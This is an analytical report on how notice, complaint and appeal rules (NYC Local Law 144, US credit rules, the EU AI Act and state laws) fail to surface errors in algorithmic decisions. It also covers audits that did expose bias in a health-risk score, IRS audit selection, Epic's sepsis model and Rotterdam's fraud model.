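DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) sets out the law's three main requirements. An employer that uses an automated employment decision tool must have an independent auditor test it every year. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, or how highly it scores them, and divides each group's rate by that of the most favoured group. If a tool passes 30% of men and 21% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.7.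 The employer must post a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell candidates in New York City that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses.

Employers must tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. They must also disclose the type and source of the data and how long they keep it, and explain how to request an alternative process or an accommodation, according to DCI Consulting's *NYC Local Law 144*. But they don't have to grant an alternative unless another law requires one, for example because of a disability, so most candidates can avoid the tool only by not applying.

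The law provides for notice and a form of public disclosure, but it does not set a minimum impact ratio, require employers to explain rejections, or give applicants a right to contest the result. It also does not bind the companies that build the software, which usually hold the data an auditor would need.

The definition of a covered tool leaves employers a lot of room. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. So two employers can use the same model and have different duties. In the earlier example, a recruiter read only the top 30 of 400 ranked applications. The employer arguably relied on the ranking alone to reject the other 370, but it could describe the ranking as one input among several, and no applicant would know enough to contradict it.

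### Eighteen audit reports and thirteen notices

*Null Compliance* (2024) measured what a job seeker could find. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and LinkedIn and Indeed profiles of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers checked what the students found and wrote to the employers to ask what the students had missed. In total, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted a report and 12 had posted a notice.

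Students often ran out of time after clicking through 17 to 19 pages. In some of the supposed notices, the employer said it did not use such tools. One employer posted an audit report with a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered. Only three notices mentioned the types of data the tool collected and used.

The study does not show that about 95% of employers broke the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or might email its notices after people apply. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see emailed notices. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this problem, in which an outsider who finds nothing cannot tell whether an employer is obeying the law or breaking it. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' letters, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. The sample also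 consisted largely of companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the study provides little evidence about, for example, warehouse jobs.

Of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits, only nine were below 0.8, the threshold that American regulators use as a rule of thumb for possible discrimination. But auditors told the same research group in a companion study that many tools on the market fall below that threshold, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Declining would be rational, because the maximum fine under Local Law 144 is $1,500 a day, about $550,000 a year, whereas a published ratio of 0.7 could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case.

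The law did change some employers' behaviour even though nobody had complained. One company told the researchers that it had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York City, and Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* found others that had avoided using them, although nobody was enforcing the law. Applicants to those employers avoid the model's mistakes but can still be affected by a recruiter's.

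### Two complaints in two years

The city relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law. In June 2025 the department's commissioner told a city council committee that the department had not received a significant number of complaints. The commissioner added that the department was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to enforce the law (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

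The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work in December 2025. It covered July 2023 to June 2025 and counted two complaints about hiring tools, according to a local news report, Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). That count is consistent with Mayuga's testimony and with Cunningham and Witt (2026), who put the number at "very few" in a legal summary in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*.

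The same department received many complaints about other matters. It received 1,311 about worker protection in 2023 (*Worker Protection Data 2023*) and 2,519 in 2024 (*Worker Protection Data 2024*). Complaints under the city's laws for delivery workers rose from 145 to 1,007, probably in large part because a minimum pay rate for app-based couriers took effect in December 2023, and couriers can compare their pay with that rate. After the city restricted brokers' fees for tenants in June 2025, the department handled more than 1,600 inquiries and complaints by March 2026 (The Real Deal, *Enforcement lags as broker fee complaints mount under FARE Act*, 2026). These figures show that New Yorkers complain to the department when they can see what they have paid or been paid.

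The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint channel by phoning 311, the city's general helpline, and posing as people with a complaint about a hiring tool. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that 75% of the calls never reached the department. Most went to other agencies, and an operator told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. The staff made only 12 test calls, of which three reached the department, according to the vendor blog post *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. With so few calls, the true rate of misrouting could be anywhere from a little over 40% to about 95%.

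Most of the missing complaints must never have been made, so misrouting explains only a small part of the shortfall. If the helpline lost three complaints in four and two arrived, people made about eight. Allowing for chance, they might have made 30, which is still very few for a city with millions of workers.

The law's design makes it almost inevitable that few applicants will complain. On its page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the department invites people to report employers that used a tool without the required audit, publication or notice. Applicants have little to report under this law if they receive a proper notice, even if the tool misjudged them badly. Those who receive no notice may have a valid complaint, but they have no way of knowing that a tool was used.

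So the two complaints can't show whether notice works. Suppose notice raises complaints from 1 to 18 for every 10,000 failures, as in the calculation above, but only 3% of the people affected receive a notice. The total would rise from 1 to about 1.5, which is too small a difference to detect. (The 3% is the share of employers with a notice the students could find, so the share of applicants who received one might be quite different.) A fair test would need a large group who received a clear notice, a similar group who did not, and an office that accepted complaints about the result itself.

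The Comptroller's staff also rechecked 32 companies whose published audits the department had reviewed. They found at least 17 potential problems, compared with the department's one, involving such matters as audit quality, the auditor's independence and how the employer had posted the results. These companies came from lists of employers that had published something, so the exercise compares two readings of the same documents. It doesn't cover employers that posted no audit, which likely include the worst cases.

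The department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better routing of complaints and closer checks of audits. It declined to research why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without complaints. That was a poor choice, because how much better routing would help depends on why so few people complain.

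The department has since changed its approach. Under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, it has more staff, a larger budget and a new research and analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decisions among the department's priorities. In May 2026 a council member introduced a bill to create an AI oversight office within the department, with an online complaint portal. The portal would help people who already suspect that an algorithm was used. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

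### Where people do learn of a decision

For decades, American lenders have had to explain why they refuse credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns down an application must notify the applicant, normally within 30 days, and either state the main reasons or explain how to get them. If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report. The applicant can then get a free copy and dispute mistakes in it. These duties apply whether a person or a model made the decision.

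Access to the underlying record can expose many errors. In a 2012 US Federal Trade Commission study, 1,001 people checked their credit reports with help from the researchers. About a quarter found at least one potentially important error, a fifth got a report changed after a dispute, and about 5% moved into a better risk category. Most borrowers don't have such help, so they may find fewer errors. The study also concerned mistakes in the data, such as a listed debt that the borrower has repaid. Checking the report may not reveal that a model gives too much weight to a recent change of address, because every fact in the report may be correct.

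A current lawsuit, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, could extend this arrangement to hiring. It tests whether the Fair Credit Reporting Act covers scores from AI hiring tools (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*). If it does, some rejected applicants would be able to see and correct the file behind their score. This would help the applicant ranked 212th more than a job advertisement that disclosed the use of AI, because they might find that the software had misread their career history.

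Many health insurance denials are never appealed, even though an insurer that refuses to pay must normally send the patient a letter with reasons and instructions for an appeal. KFF, an American health policy research group, reports that in 2023 insurers in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover many older Americans, fully or partly denied 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials, and the insurers at least partly reversed 81.7% of the decisions appealed.

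People insured through HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace, appealed fewer than 1% of their denied claims in the same year, according to KFF. Insurers upheld 56% of the denials that were appealed and reversed the rest. One likely reason for the difference in appeal rates is that a refusal in advance delays treatment, which gives the doctor a reason to help, while many denied claims are bills for care already received. Neither set of figures separates denials that involved AI from other denials. But they suggest a rough upper limit on how many complaints disclosure laws could bring back, since around nine in ten people or more did not appeal even when they had a letter, a reason and a way to appeal.

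Online platforms in the European Union have a similar duty on a much larger scale. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a post, suspends an account or reduces a post's visibility must send the user a statement of reasons, with some exceptions such as bulk spam. The statement must disclose whether the platform used automated means. The user has at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform may not use software alone to decide the complaint. The user can also take the dispute to an independent settlement body.

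The rule on visibility matters most for embedded AI. Without it, a user whose post was demoted by a ranking model would see only that few people responded, and might conclude that the post was dull. Platforms file billions of statements in a public database, and the European Commission counts tens of millions of decisions that platforms have reversed after complaints. These numbers are unsurprising because appealing usually takes a few clicks. But the duty covers only restrictions on content that the platform considers illegal or against its rules. When ordinary ranking places a post low because the model wrongly predicts that nobody will like it, the platform issues no statement.

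### Why reversal rates are not error rates

It would be easy to read KFF's figures as evidence that Medicare Advantage insurers get 82% of their denials wrong. They don't support that conclusion, because the people who appeal are not a random sample. Let *e* be the share of denials that are wrong, and let *a* and *b* be the shares of wrong and correct denials that people appeal. If every appeal reaches the right answer, then

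reversal rate = *ea* ÷ (*ea* + (1 − *e*)*b*)

An insurer's figures give the share of denials that people appealed and the share of those appeals that succeeded. Those two figures are not enough to work out three unknowns: the share of denials that were wrong, the share of wrong denials that people appealed, and the share of correct denials that people appealed. Suppose that 10% of denials were wrong, and that people appealed 96% of the wrong ones and about 2% of the rest. The insurer would report that people appealed about 12% of denials and won 82% of the appeals. It would report the same figures if 82% of denials were wrong and people appealed about 12% of all denials at random.

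Successful appeals covered 9.6% of all denials (11.7% × 81.7%), so at least that share was wrong if every reversal corrected a mistake. If every denial that nobody appealed was also wrong, the share rises to 98%. A range from 10% to 98% is of little use to a regulator, and even the lower limit may be too high. An insurer may reverse a decision because the doctor sent a missing test result, in which case the original denial might have been reasonable on the evidence the insurer had. Appeal panels also make mistakes.

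Michigan's unemployment agency later reviewed fraud findings that nobody had appealed, which allows a rare comparison with the appealed ones. Claimants won 92% of their appeals, while the agency's review reversed about 70% of the unappealed findings. The two reviews used different standards, so the gap is only approximate. The appeals overstated the error rate, but they still showed that the system was terrible. The overstatement could be much larger for a better system, because a few well-chosen appeals can produce a high reversal rate even when nearly all decisions are correct.

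Individual reversals are still useful to a deployer. If an insurer reverses 500 denials for the same scan, its staff have good reason to examine the rule behind those denials. But they can't learn how often the rule fails without also checking some of the denials that nobody appealed.

### The law in December 2026

The rules on notice, reasons and complaints are changing quickly, and several of them do not yet apply.

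| Rule | What it gives the affected person | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 15 | On request, confirmation of a fully automated decision and meaningful information about its logic | In force since 2018 |
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Protection from significant decisions by software alone, with exceptions; where the exceptions are contract or consent, human review and a right to contest | In force since 2018 |
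| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Notice that a high-risk system makes or assists a decision about them | Postponed to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit |
| EU AI Act, Article 85 | A right to complain to a regulator about a breach of the Act | In force since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the system's role in a significant adverse decision | Formally in force since August 2026, but depends on the postponed high-risk rules |
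| Illinois, HB 3773 | Notice when an employer uses AI in employment decisions | In force since 1 January 2026, detailed rules postponed |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Notice, an explanation, correction of data and human review | Due to start on 1 January 2027 |
| California privacy regulations | Notice, access to information about the logic and, with exceptions, an opt-out | Businesses must comply by 1 January 2027 |

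The GDPR is the EU's general data protection law. Its main weakness here is the phrase "based solely on automated processing", since an employer can say that a recruiter made the final choice. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this escape route in December 2023. It held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. In February 2025 the court added that an explanation must describe, in terms the person can understand, how the system actually used their data. Handing over a formula is not enough. Still, a person who requests information under Article 15 must already suspect that there is something to ask about. (The GDPR does also require organisations to disclose such decisions in advance, in practice usually in a privacy policy.)

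The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) enacted the proposed postponement of the AI Act's high-risk rules in July 2026. It also delays deployers' duties, including those in Article 26. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the new date for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services is December 2027. The regulation did not postpone Articles 85 and 86, which are in a different part of the Act.

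Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that rely on high-risk systems, but the rules that classify a system as high-risk will not apply for another year. A rejected applicant who invoked Article 86 today would probably not get an explanation. Article 85 is more useful because people can already use it to complain about breaches of rules that do apply, such as the Act's bans on certain practices. The new regulation lets the EU's AI Office act on such complaints against the systems it supervises, mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those inside very large platforms.

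The Act will cover a high-risk system already in use before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If a company began selling a hiring model in 2026 and never substantially redesigned it, private employers could lawfully keep using it to score applicants without any notice under the Act.

In the United States, Illinois has made it a civil rights violation for an employer to use AI in covered employment decisions without notice. Cunningham and Witt point out that the law defines AI broadly enough to include features of ordinary office software. The statute leaves the timing and content of the notice to the state's human rights department, but the department had postponed its rule-making as of June 2026, so employers must give notice without official rules on what to include.

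Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026, before the old one had taken effect. The new act requires notice before use, three years of records, a plain-language explanation, a chance to correct data and meaningful human review, according to Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules*. The extra duties concern an "adverse outcome", which Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) describes as a decision that materially reduces someone's access to an opportunity or service, or gives them materially worse terms. This could include a high price that the customer would never have recognised as a failure. The act's start date is uncertain. Skadden says it depends on the attorney general finishing the necessary rules in time, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warns that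 a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it.

California's privacy regulations cover significant decisions about jobs, housing, credit, education and health care, but only where software replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. A separate bill, SB 947, was awaiting the governor's decision in September 2026. Mills reports that it would ban employers from using AI alone to dismiss or discipline workers and require notice after such decisions.

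Connecticut's rules for employers start in October 2027. The notice must include the tool's trade name, the data it uses and its sources, and a way to contact the deployer. The trade name could be very useful because applicants to 200 employers could discover that the same product had assessed all of them. Earlier versions of the bill would also have required employers to state the main reasons for an adverse decision, but legislators removed this requirement.

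Public registers mostly cover governments. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened theirs in 2020, British government departments publish records of their algorithmic tools, and New York City's agencies must list the ones they use every year. The AI Act will add an EU database of high-risk systems, in which public authorities must also register their use. Private employers and banks will not have to register theirs, so an applicant could look up a hiring model in the database without learning which companies use it. Registers also do not guarantee good oversight. In August 2026 the New York State Comptroller found that the city had only partly carried out 2023 recommendations on its agencies' use of AI, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

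### Notices that are ignored, vague or too numerous

Critics of disclosure laws have good evidence that people ignore notices. *Null Compliance* cites a 2008 calculation by McDonald and Cranor that reading the privacy policies people encounter would take each person hundreds of hours a year. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs. Someone in that position is unlikely to study 100 notices, and would waste the effort on every application that went well.

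Vague notices don't help even people who read them carefully. If nearly every employer writes that it "may use AI to support recruitment", applicants can't tell whether an employer's model rejected them or the employer only uses AI to schedule interviews. Broad definitions such as the one in Illinois could make this worse by requiring notice for trivial features. Narrow definitions require too little notice. In New York City, 23 of 26 employers said that the law did not apply to them. A reasonable compromise would be to define the tools broadly but require notice only when a system materially contributed to a refusal or a worse price.

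Notices can also have unintended effects. A field experiment by Leibbrandt and List (2018), also cited in *Null Compliance*, found that employers' equal opportunity statements reduced applications from minority job seekers. Kang and coauthors (2016) found that such statements could encourage minority applicants to reveal more about themselves, which exposed them to biased decisions. A notice about AI might likewise discourage the people a model treats worst from applying. The employer would then have fewer failures to hear about, even though the model was no fairer.

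None of this research measured whether telling people that AI was used leads them to report its mistakes. The studies looked at diversity statements and privacy policies, most of which appear before anything has gone wrong. Someone who receives a notice with a rejection has a reason to read it. The credit rules and the part of Colorado's act on adverse outcomes both time their notices this way. Such notices will plausibly work better than a line in a job advertisement, but the evidence for this is indirect.

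An employer or regulator could test the idea cheaply by randomly assigning rejected applicants to receive the usual email, an email that names the tool, or one that also lists the main facts the tool relied on and offers a human review. Staff would count the requests for review in each group and reassess a random sample of all the rejections, including those that nobody questioned. The sample would show whether the extra requests came from applicants the model had misjudged or from those who were merely disappointed. If a notice doubled complaints but no more of the misjudged applicants came forward, it would give the recruiter more work and reveal very little about the model.

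## What have audits with access to internal records found?

An employer can recheck a random sample of its rejections without waiting for a complaint, because it already has the files. Outsiders rarely see such files, but in a few cases researchers, hospital staff and journalists have used internal records to audit embedded AI. They found serious failures in systems that had been running for years.

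### A health score that predicted costs

Many US hospitals use a commercial score to choose which patients get extra help, such as a dedicated nurse. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used score that affected millions of patients. The number was 70 million, according to the full title of the conference version, *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions* (2019).

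The researchers obtained the scores, bills and medical records of about 6,000 Black and 44,000 White patients at a large teaching hospital, covering 2013 to 2015. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic referral to the extra-help programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

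The software did not use race. Its developer had trained it to predict a patient's future health costs, which are easy to find in insurance records and tend to rise with illness. But costs also depend on how much care a person gets. Suppose two people are equally ill with diabetes and kidney disease. One sees specialists regularly and costs $12,000 a year, while the other sees them less often because it is hard to take time off work, and costs $8,000. A model that predicts both bills perfectly will rank the first person higher. Black patients at the hospital cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so they had to be sicker to reach the same score.

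Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that the bias cut the number of Black patients identified for extra help by more than half. In a simulation, they replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. The share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Diagnoses are an imperfect measure of illness because people who rarely see a doctor receive fewer of them. This would tend to hide illness among Black patients and make the estimated effect of the bias too low.

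The developer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Together with the researchers, it tried predicting a combination of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. They planned to include this change in a later version. The published results cover only the trial version, so they do not show what hospitals use today.

### Tax audits and unrecorded race

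The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits a small share of tax returns. Many of these tax audits concern the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment for people with low and moderate earnings. An automated program called the Dependent Database selects about three-quarters of the audited returns that claim the credit, and no examiner reviews its selections at that stage.

Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, analysed 148 million returns for 2014 and about 780,000 tax audits. They had published a first version in January 2023. They wanted to know whether the IRS audited Black taxpayers more often than others, but the IRS does not record race, so they estimated it from each person's first name, surname and neighbourhood. The method can be written as

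odds of being Black = population odds × first-name ratio × surname ratio × neighbourhood ratio

where each ratio is how much more common the name or neighbourhood is among Black people than among everyone else. About 12% of Americans are Black, so the population odds are 12 to 88. If someone's first name is twice as common among Black people, their surname three times and their neighbourhood four times, the odds rise 24-fold, which gives a 77% probability. The multiplication treats the three clues as independent once race is known. That is probably false, for example if some first names are especially common in mostly Black neighbourhoods, in which case the method counts the same clue twice.

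The researchers used these probabilities to estimate the gap in two ways. The weighted estimate counts a taxpayer with a 77% probability of being Black as 0.77 of a Black taxpayer and 0.23 of a non-Black one. For the linear estimate, the researchers fitted a straight line to the audit rate at each probability and took the difference between the line's values at 0% and 100%.

An invented example shows how each estimate can go wrong. Northside and Southside each have 10,000 taxpayers. Northside is 80% Black and Southside is 20% Black, and the analyst knows nothing else about the residents. The tax agency audits 4% of Black taxpayers and 1% of others, a gap of 3 percentage points, so it audits 340 people in Northside and 160 in Southside. The weighted estimate assigns 80% of Northside's audits and 20% of Southside's to Black taxpayers. The estimated audit rate is then 3.04% for Black taxpayers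 and 1.96% for everyone else, a gap of 1.1 points. This is too low because the estimate spreads each district's audits evenly over its residents, although Black residents were audited at a higher rate than their neighbors. The linear estimate is correct here. The audit rate rises by 1.8 points as the Black share rises by 60 points, which implies a 3-point rise as the share goes from 0% to 100%.

Now suppose that something else about Northside, such as lower incomes, raises every resident's audit rate by 0.6 points. The true gap between Black and other taxpayers becomes 3.4 points, because a larger share of Black taxpayers than of other taxpayers live in Northside. The linear estimate is then too high, at 4 points, and the weighted estimate is still too low, at 1.4 points.

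Elzayn and colleagues prove the general result. If *Y* is whether the IRS audited a return, *B* is whether the taxpayer is Black and *b* is the estimated probability, then in a large enough sample

weighted estimate = true gap − E[Cov(*Y*, *B* | *b*)] ÷ Var(*B*)

linear estimate = true gap + E[Cov(*Y*, *b* | *B*)] ÷ Var(*b*)

The first covariance is positive if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more than non-Black taxpayers with the same estimated probability of being Black. The second is positive if, among taxpayers of the same race, the IRS audits those with a higher estimated probability more. When both are positive, the true gap lies between the two estimates.

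Checking this requires knowing some people's actual race, so Treasury economists matched tax records to about 2.5 million North Carolina voters who had reported their race. Both covariances were positive among taxpayers overall and among those who claimed the credit. For people who did not claim it, the researchers could not confirm that the linear estimate was an upper limit. North Carolina may also differ from the rest of the country, although the results were similar with voter records from six other states and when race was estimated from neighbourhoods alone.

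The weighted estimate of the audit rate was 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others. With the linear estimate as the upper limit, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. Only about a fifth of the gap arose because Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the earned income tax credit, whose claimants the IRS audits more often. More than two-thirds arose because the IRS audited Black claimants at a higher rate than other claimants.

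### Why the gap arose and what the IRS did

A tax agency normally learns who underpaid only by auditing them, so its ordinary records reveal little about people it hasn't audited. The IRS also audits some people at random for research, and Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 of these audits to study what its selection program was missing. Black claimants underreported more tax on average, but the IRS also audited them more often than other claimants who had underreported similar amounts.

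The disparity arose largely because the program was designed to find people who claimed too much in credits, for instance by claiming a child who did not live with them. The claimants with the most unpaid tax were people who hid business income, and they were disproportionately non-Black. In the researchers' simulation, a program that pursued total unpaid tax selected Black claimants at a lower rate than others. It also found more unpaid tax, although each tax audit cost more because checking a business takes longer than checking a child's address.

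The health score had a similar fault. Its developer chose to predict costs, and the IRS chose to look for excessive credit claims. Both could have made their predictions more accurate without removing the bias.

Missing data probably widened the racial gap in audit rates. TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), from the inspector general who oversees the IRS, reports that the agency often lacked fathers' social security numbers, especially for Black and Hispanic fathers, and so could not confirm that they were related to the children they claimed. The IRS also blamed dishonest tax preparers who target vulnerable customers, but the Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) could not verify this explanation. By the IRS's own estimates, Black people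 made up 20% of claimants and 26% of those who used high-risk preparers. Black claimants were therefore about 1.4 times as likely as others to use one, which is too small a difference to explain a roughly threefold gap by itself.

In a September 2023 letter to the Senate, the IRS (2023) said its own work had confirmed the general findings. It changed how its scoring handled data on where children live, and it promised fewer audits of people claiming the credit. It started 183,607 of these audits in fiscal year 2023 and 86,521 in 2024, according to TIGTA. The drop spared many Black taxpayers an audit, but if audits fell by the same proportion for all groups, Black claimants would still be about three to four times as likely to be audited as other claimants.

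The IRS also introduced a new scoring model in 2024 and planned trials of two machine learning models. As of May 2025, it had no results on whether the changes had reduced the disparity, and no target for reducing it. It agreed to monitor the demographics of its tax audits every year. *IRS audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (Hood, September 2026) reported that the agency still audited people with the highest and lowest incomes most.

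### Missed cases of sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better when doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical records software to hospitals, released a model that repeatedly scores every patient's risk of sepsis and can alert staff. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Their doctors could see its false alarms, but when it missed a case, they got no alert to question.

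In 2021, Andrew Wong, Erkin Otles and coauthors tested Epic's sepsis model by comparing its scores with what later happened to patients in 38,455 stays at Michigan's university hospital in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays. At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67%. It would still have raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and only about one in eight of those patients had sepsis. It identified 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not promptly given antibiotics.

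The researchers also measured the area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. The model's area under the curve was 0.63, while Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83. Epic objected that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with results ranging from 0.47 to 0.83.

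One flaw was that the model used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the model could gain accuracy from that suspicion without giving the doctor any useful warning.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The software also calculated the old version's scores in the background, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients. The new version did better at every site, with an area under the curve between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with between 0.65 and 0.84 for the old one.

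The model still produced many false alarms. When the researchers set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases, between 74% and 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan but 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many more cases than it expected. The researchers also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the model cannot score them reliably. At Michigan these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so the model caught only about 42% of the total.

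Hospital records also have gaps. Wong and colleagues counted a case as sepsis only if staff had tested for an infection and given antibiotics, so patients whose sepsis nobody treated do not appear as missed cases. An alert may also prompt a doctor to order those tests and drugs, which can make a false alarm look correct. The researchers found no significant change in the recorded rate of sepsis after the new version came into use, which suggests this effect was small.

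In August 2025, four years after the problem with the original model became public, Epic reported that more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using it. Another 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the improved version.

### Suspected welfare fraud

From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a machine learning model to decide which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. It scored about 30,000 people, according to an article published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. In some cases, investigators only checked documents, but in others they reportedly visited people's homes, searched their laundry and counted toothbrushes, presumably to find out who lived there. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, found that small errors had led to benefit cuts and large repayment demands.

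Lighthouse Reports spent two years trying to obtain the code, model and training data of such a system, and filed more than 100 freedom of information requests in a dozen countries. It chose Rotterdam because of what Rotterdam was willing to release, not because the city's model was especially unusual (Lighthouse Reports, 2023). Feathers (2023) reports in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that officials also sent the journalists key information by accident.

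The journalists rebuilt the system and studied how it scored different people. With a working copy, an analyst can change one entry in a person's file and see how much the score moves. They concluded that the model discriminated by gender and ethnicity. It could discriminate by ethnicity without a field for it because it used the person's skill in Dutch, which *Rotterdam Risk Score*, an account of the project, describes as a proxy for ethnicity. The results are good evidence of how the model treated people, but they don't establish how many innocent people the city investigated because of it. The city had trained the model on people it had already investigated, and there was no random sample of everyone else like the one the IRS collects.

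In 2021, before the journalists published anything, Rotterdam paused the model after outside auditors warned that some of its data could produce biased results. The auditors also found that people could not tell whether the model had flagged them. In *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes date the model's end to 2023 and credit the journalists. Both accounts may be right, since the city could have paused the model in 2021 and abandoned it in 2023.

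Rotterdam told the journalists that it had never tested whether its model flagged vulnerable groups more often. France's family benefits agency, CNAF, admitted that it had never audited its model for bias, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Amsterdam, which had set out to build a fair model, did run such tests. An early version wrongly flagged too many people without Dutch nationality, so the city adjusted the training data. It needed records from a live trial in 2023 to learn that the adjusted model was biased in a different direction, against Dutch nationals and women. The city then dropped the project.

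Stopping one system may leave similar ones in use. Dutch authorities phased out a fraud scorecard nationally in 2020, but Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* found that several municipalities kept using other software with the same scoring method.

### Could one person have noticed?

| System | Comparison that exposed the failure | Use before the findings | Latest known position |
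|---|---|---|---|
| Health-risk score | How ill Black and White patients with the same score were | At least six years | Developer tested a less biased version |
| IRS selection program | Tax audit rates by estimated race | About 22 years, though the study covers only 2010 to 2018 | New scoring model, far fewer tax audits, no published result on the racial gap |
| Epic's first sepsis model | Alerts against later cases of sepsis | About three years | Improved successor, but over 100 organisations still used the original in 2025 |
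| Rotterdam's fraud model | Scores of different kinds of people | Four years | Discontinued |

The people affected had very different amounts of information, and a patient whom the health score passed over saw nothing. Seeing the score and the data behind it would hardly have helped the patient notice the bias, because the forecast of that patient's costs might have been correct. The bias appears only when someone compares the illnesses of many patients who have the same score.

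Taxpayers know when they are audited, but they can't see whom the IRS left alone. By the weighted estimate, nearly 99% of Black taxpayers were not audited for 2014. Those who were may have made a mistake on their return. The people whom MiDAS and Robodebt wrongly accused could check the accusation against their own earnings, but audited taxpayers may find no error in how the IRS handled their own return, because the unfairness lies in how often it overlooked similar mistakes by other people.

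One taxpayer's experience can't reveal a difference in audit rates, because being audited and not being audited are both quite possible whether the system is fair or unfair. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 1.24% and 0.43% with an ordinary significance test, an analyst would need about 2,000 randomly chosen taxpayers from each group. A few friends comparing their experiences would almost certainly learn nothing, and a community group that collected stories only from audited people would not know how many others the IRS had not audited.

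The sepsis model is a partial exception, because a doctor who reviewed a death might discover that the model had given no warning. But every such model misses some cases, so the doctor would need a count across all cases to learn whether this one missed 10% or 67%. In Rotterdam, people under investigation knew about the investigators but not about the score, and could easily have blamed the investigation on a neighbour's tip-off.

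### How the auditors got access

In the two hospital cases, the deployer already stored the model's scores alongside the patients' records, so researchers could test a commercial product without its code or the developer's help. Many deployers could do the same if they keep the scores and eventually learn what happened to the people scored. This is harder for employers, because they never see how rejected applicants would have performed.

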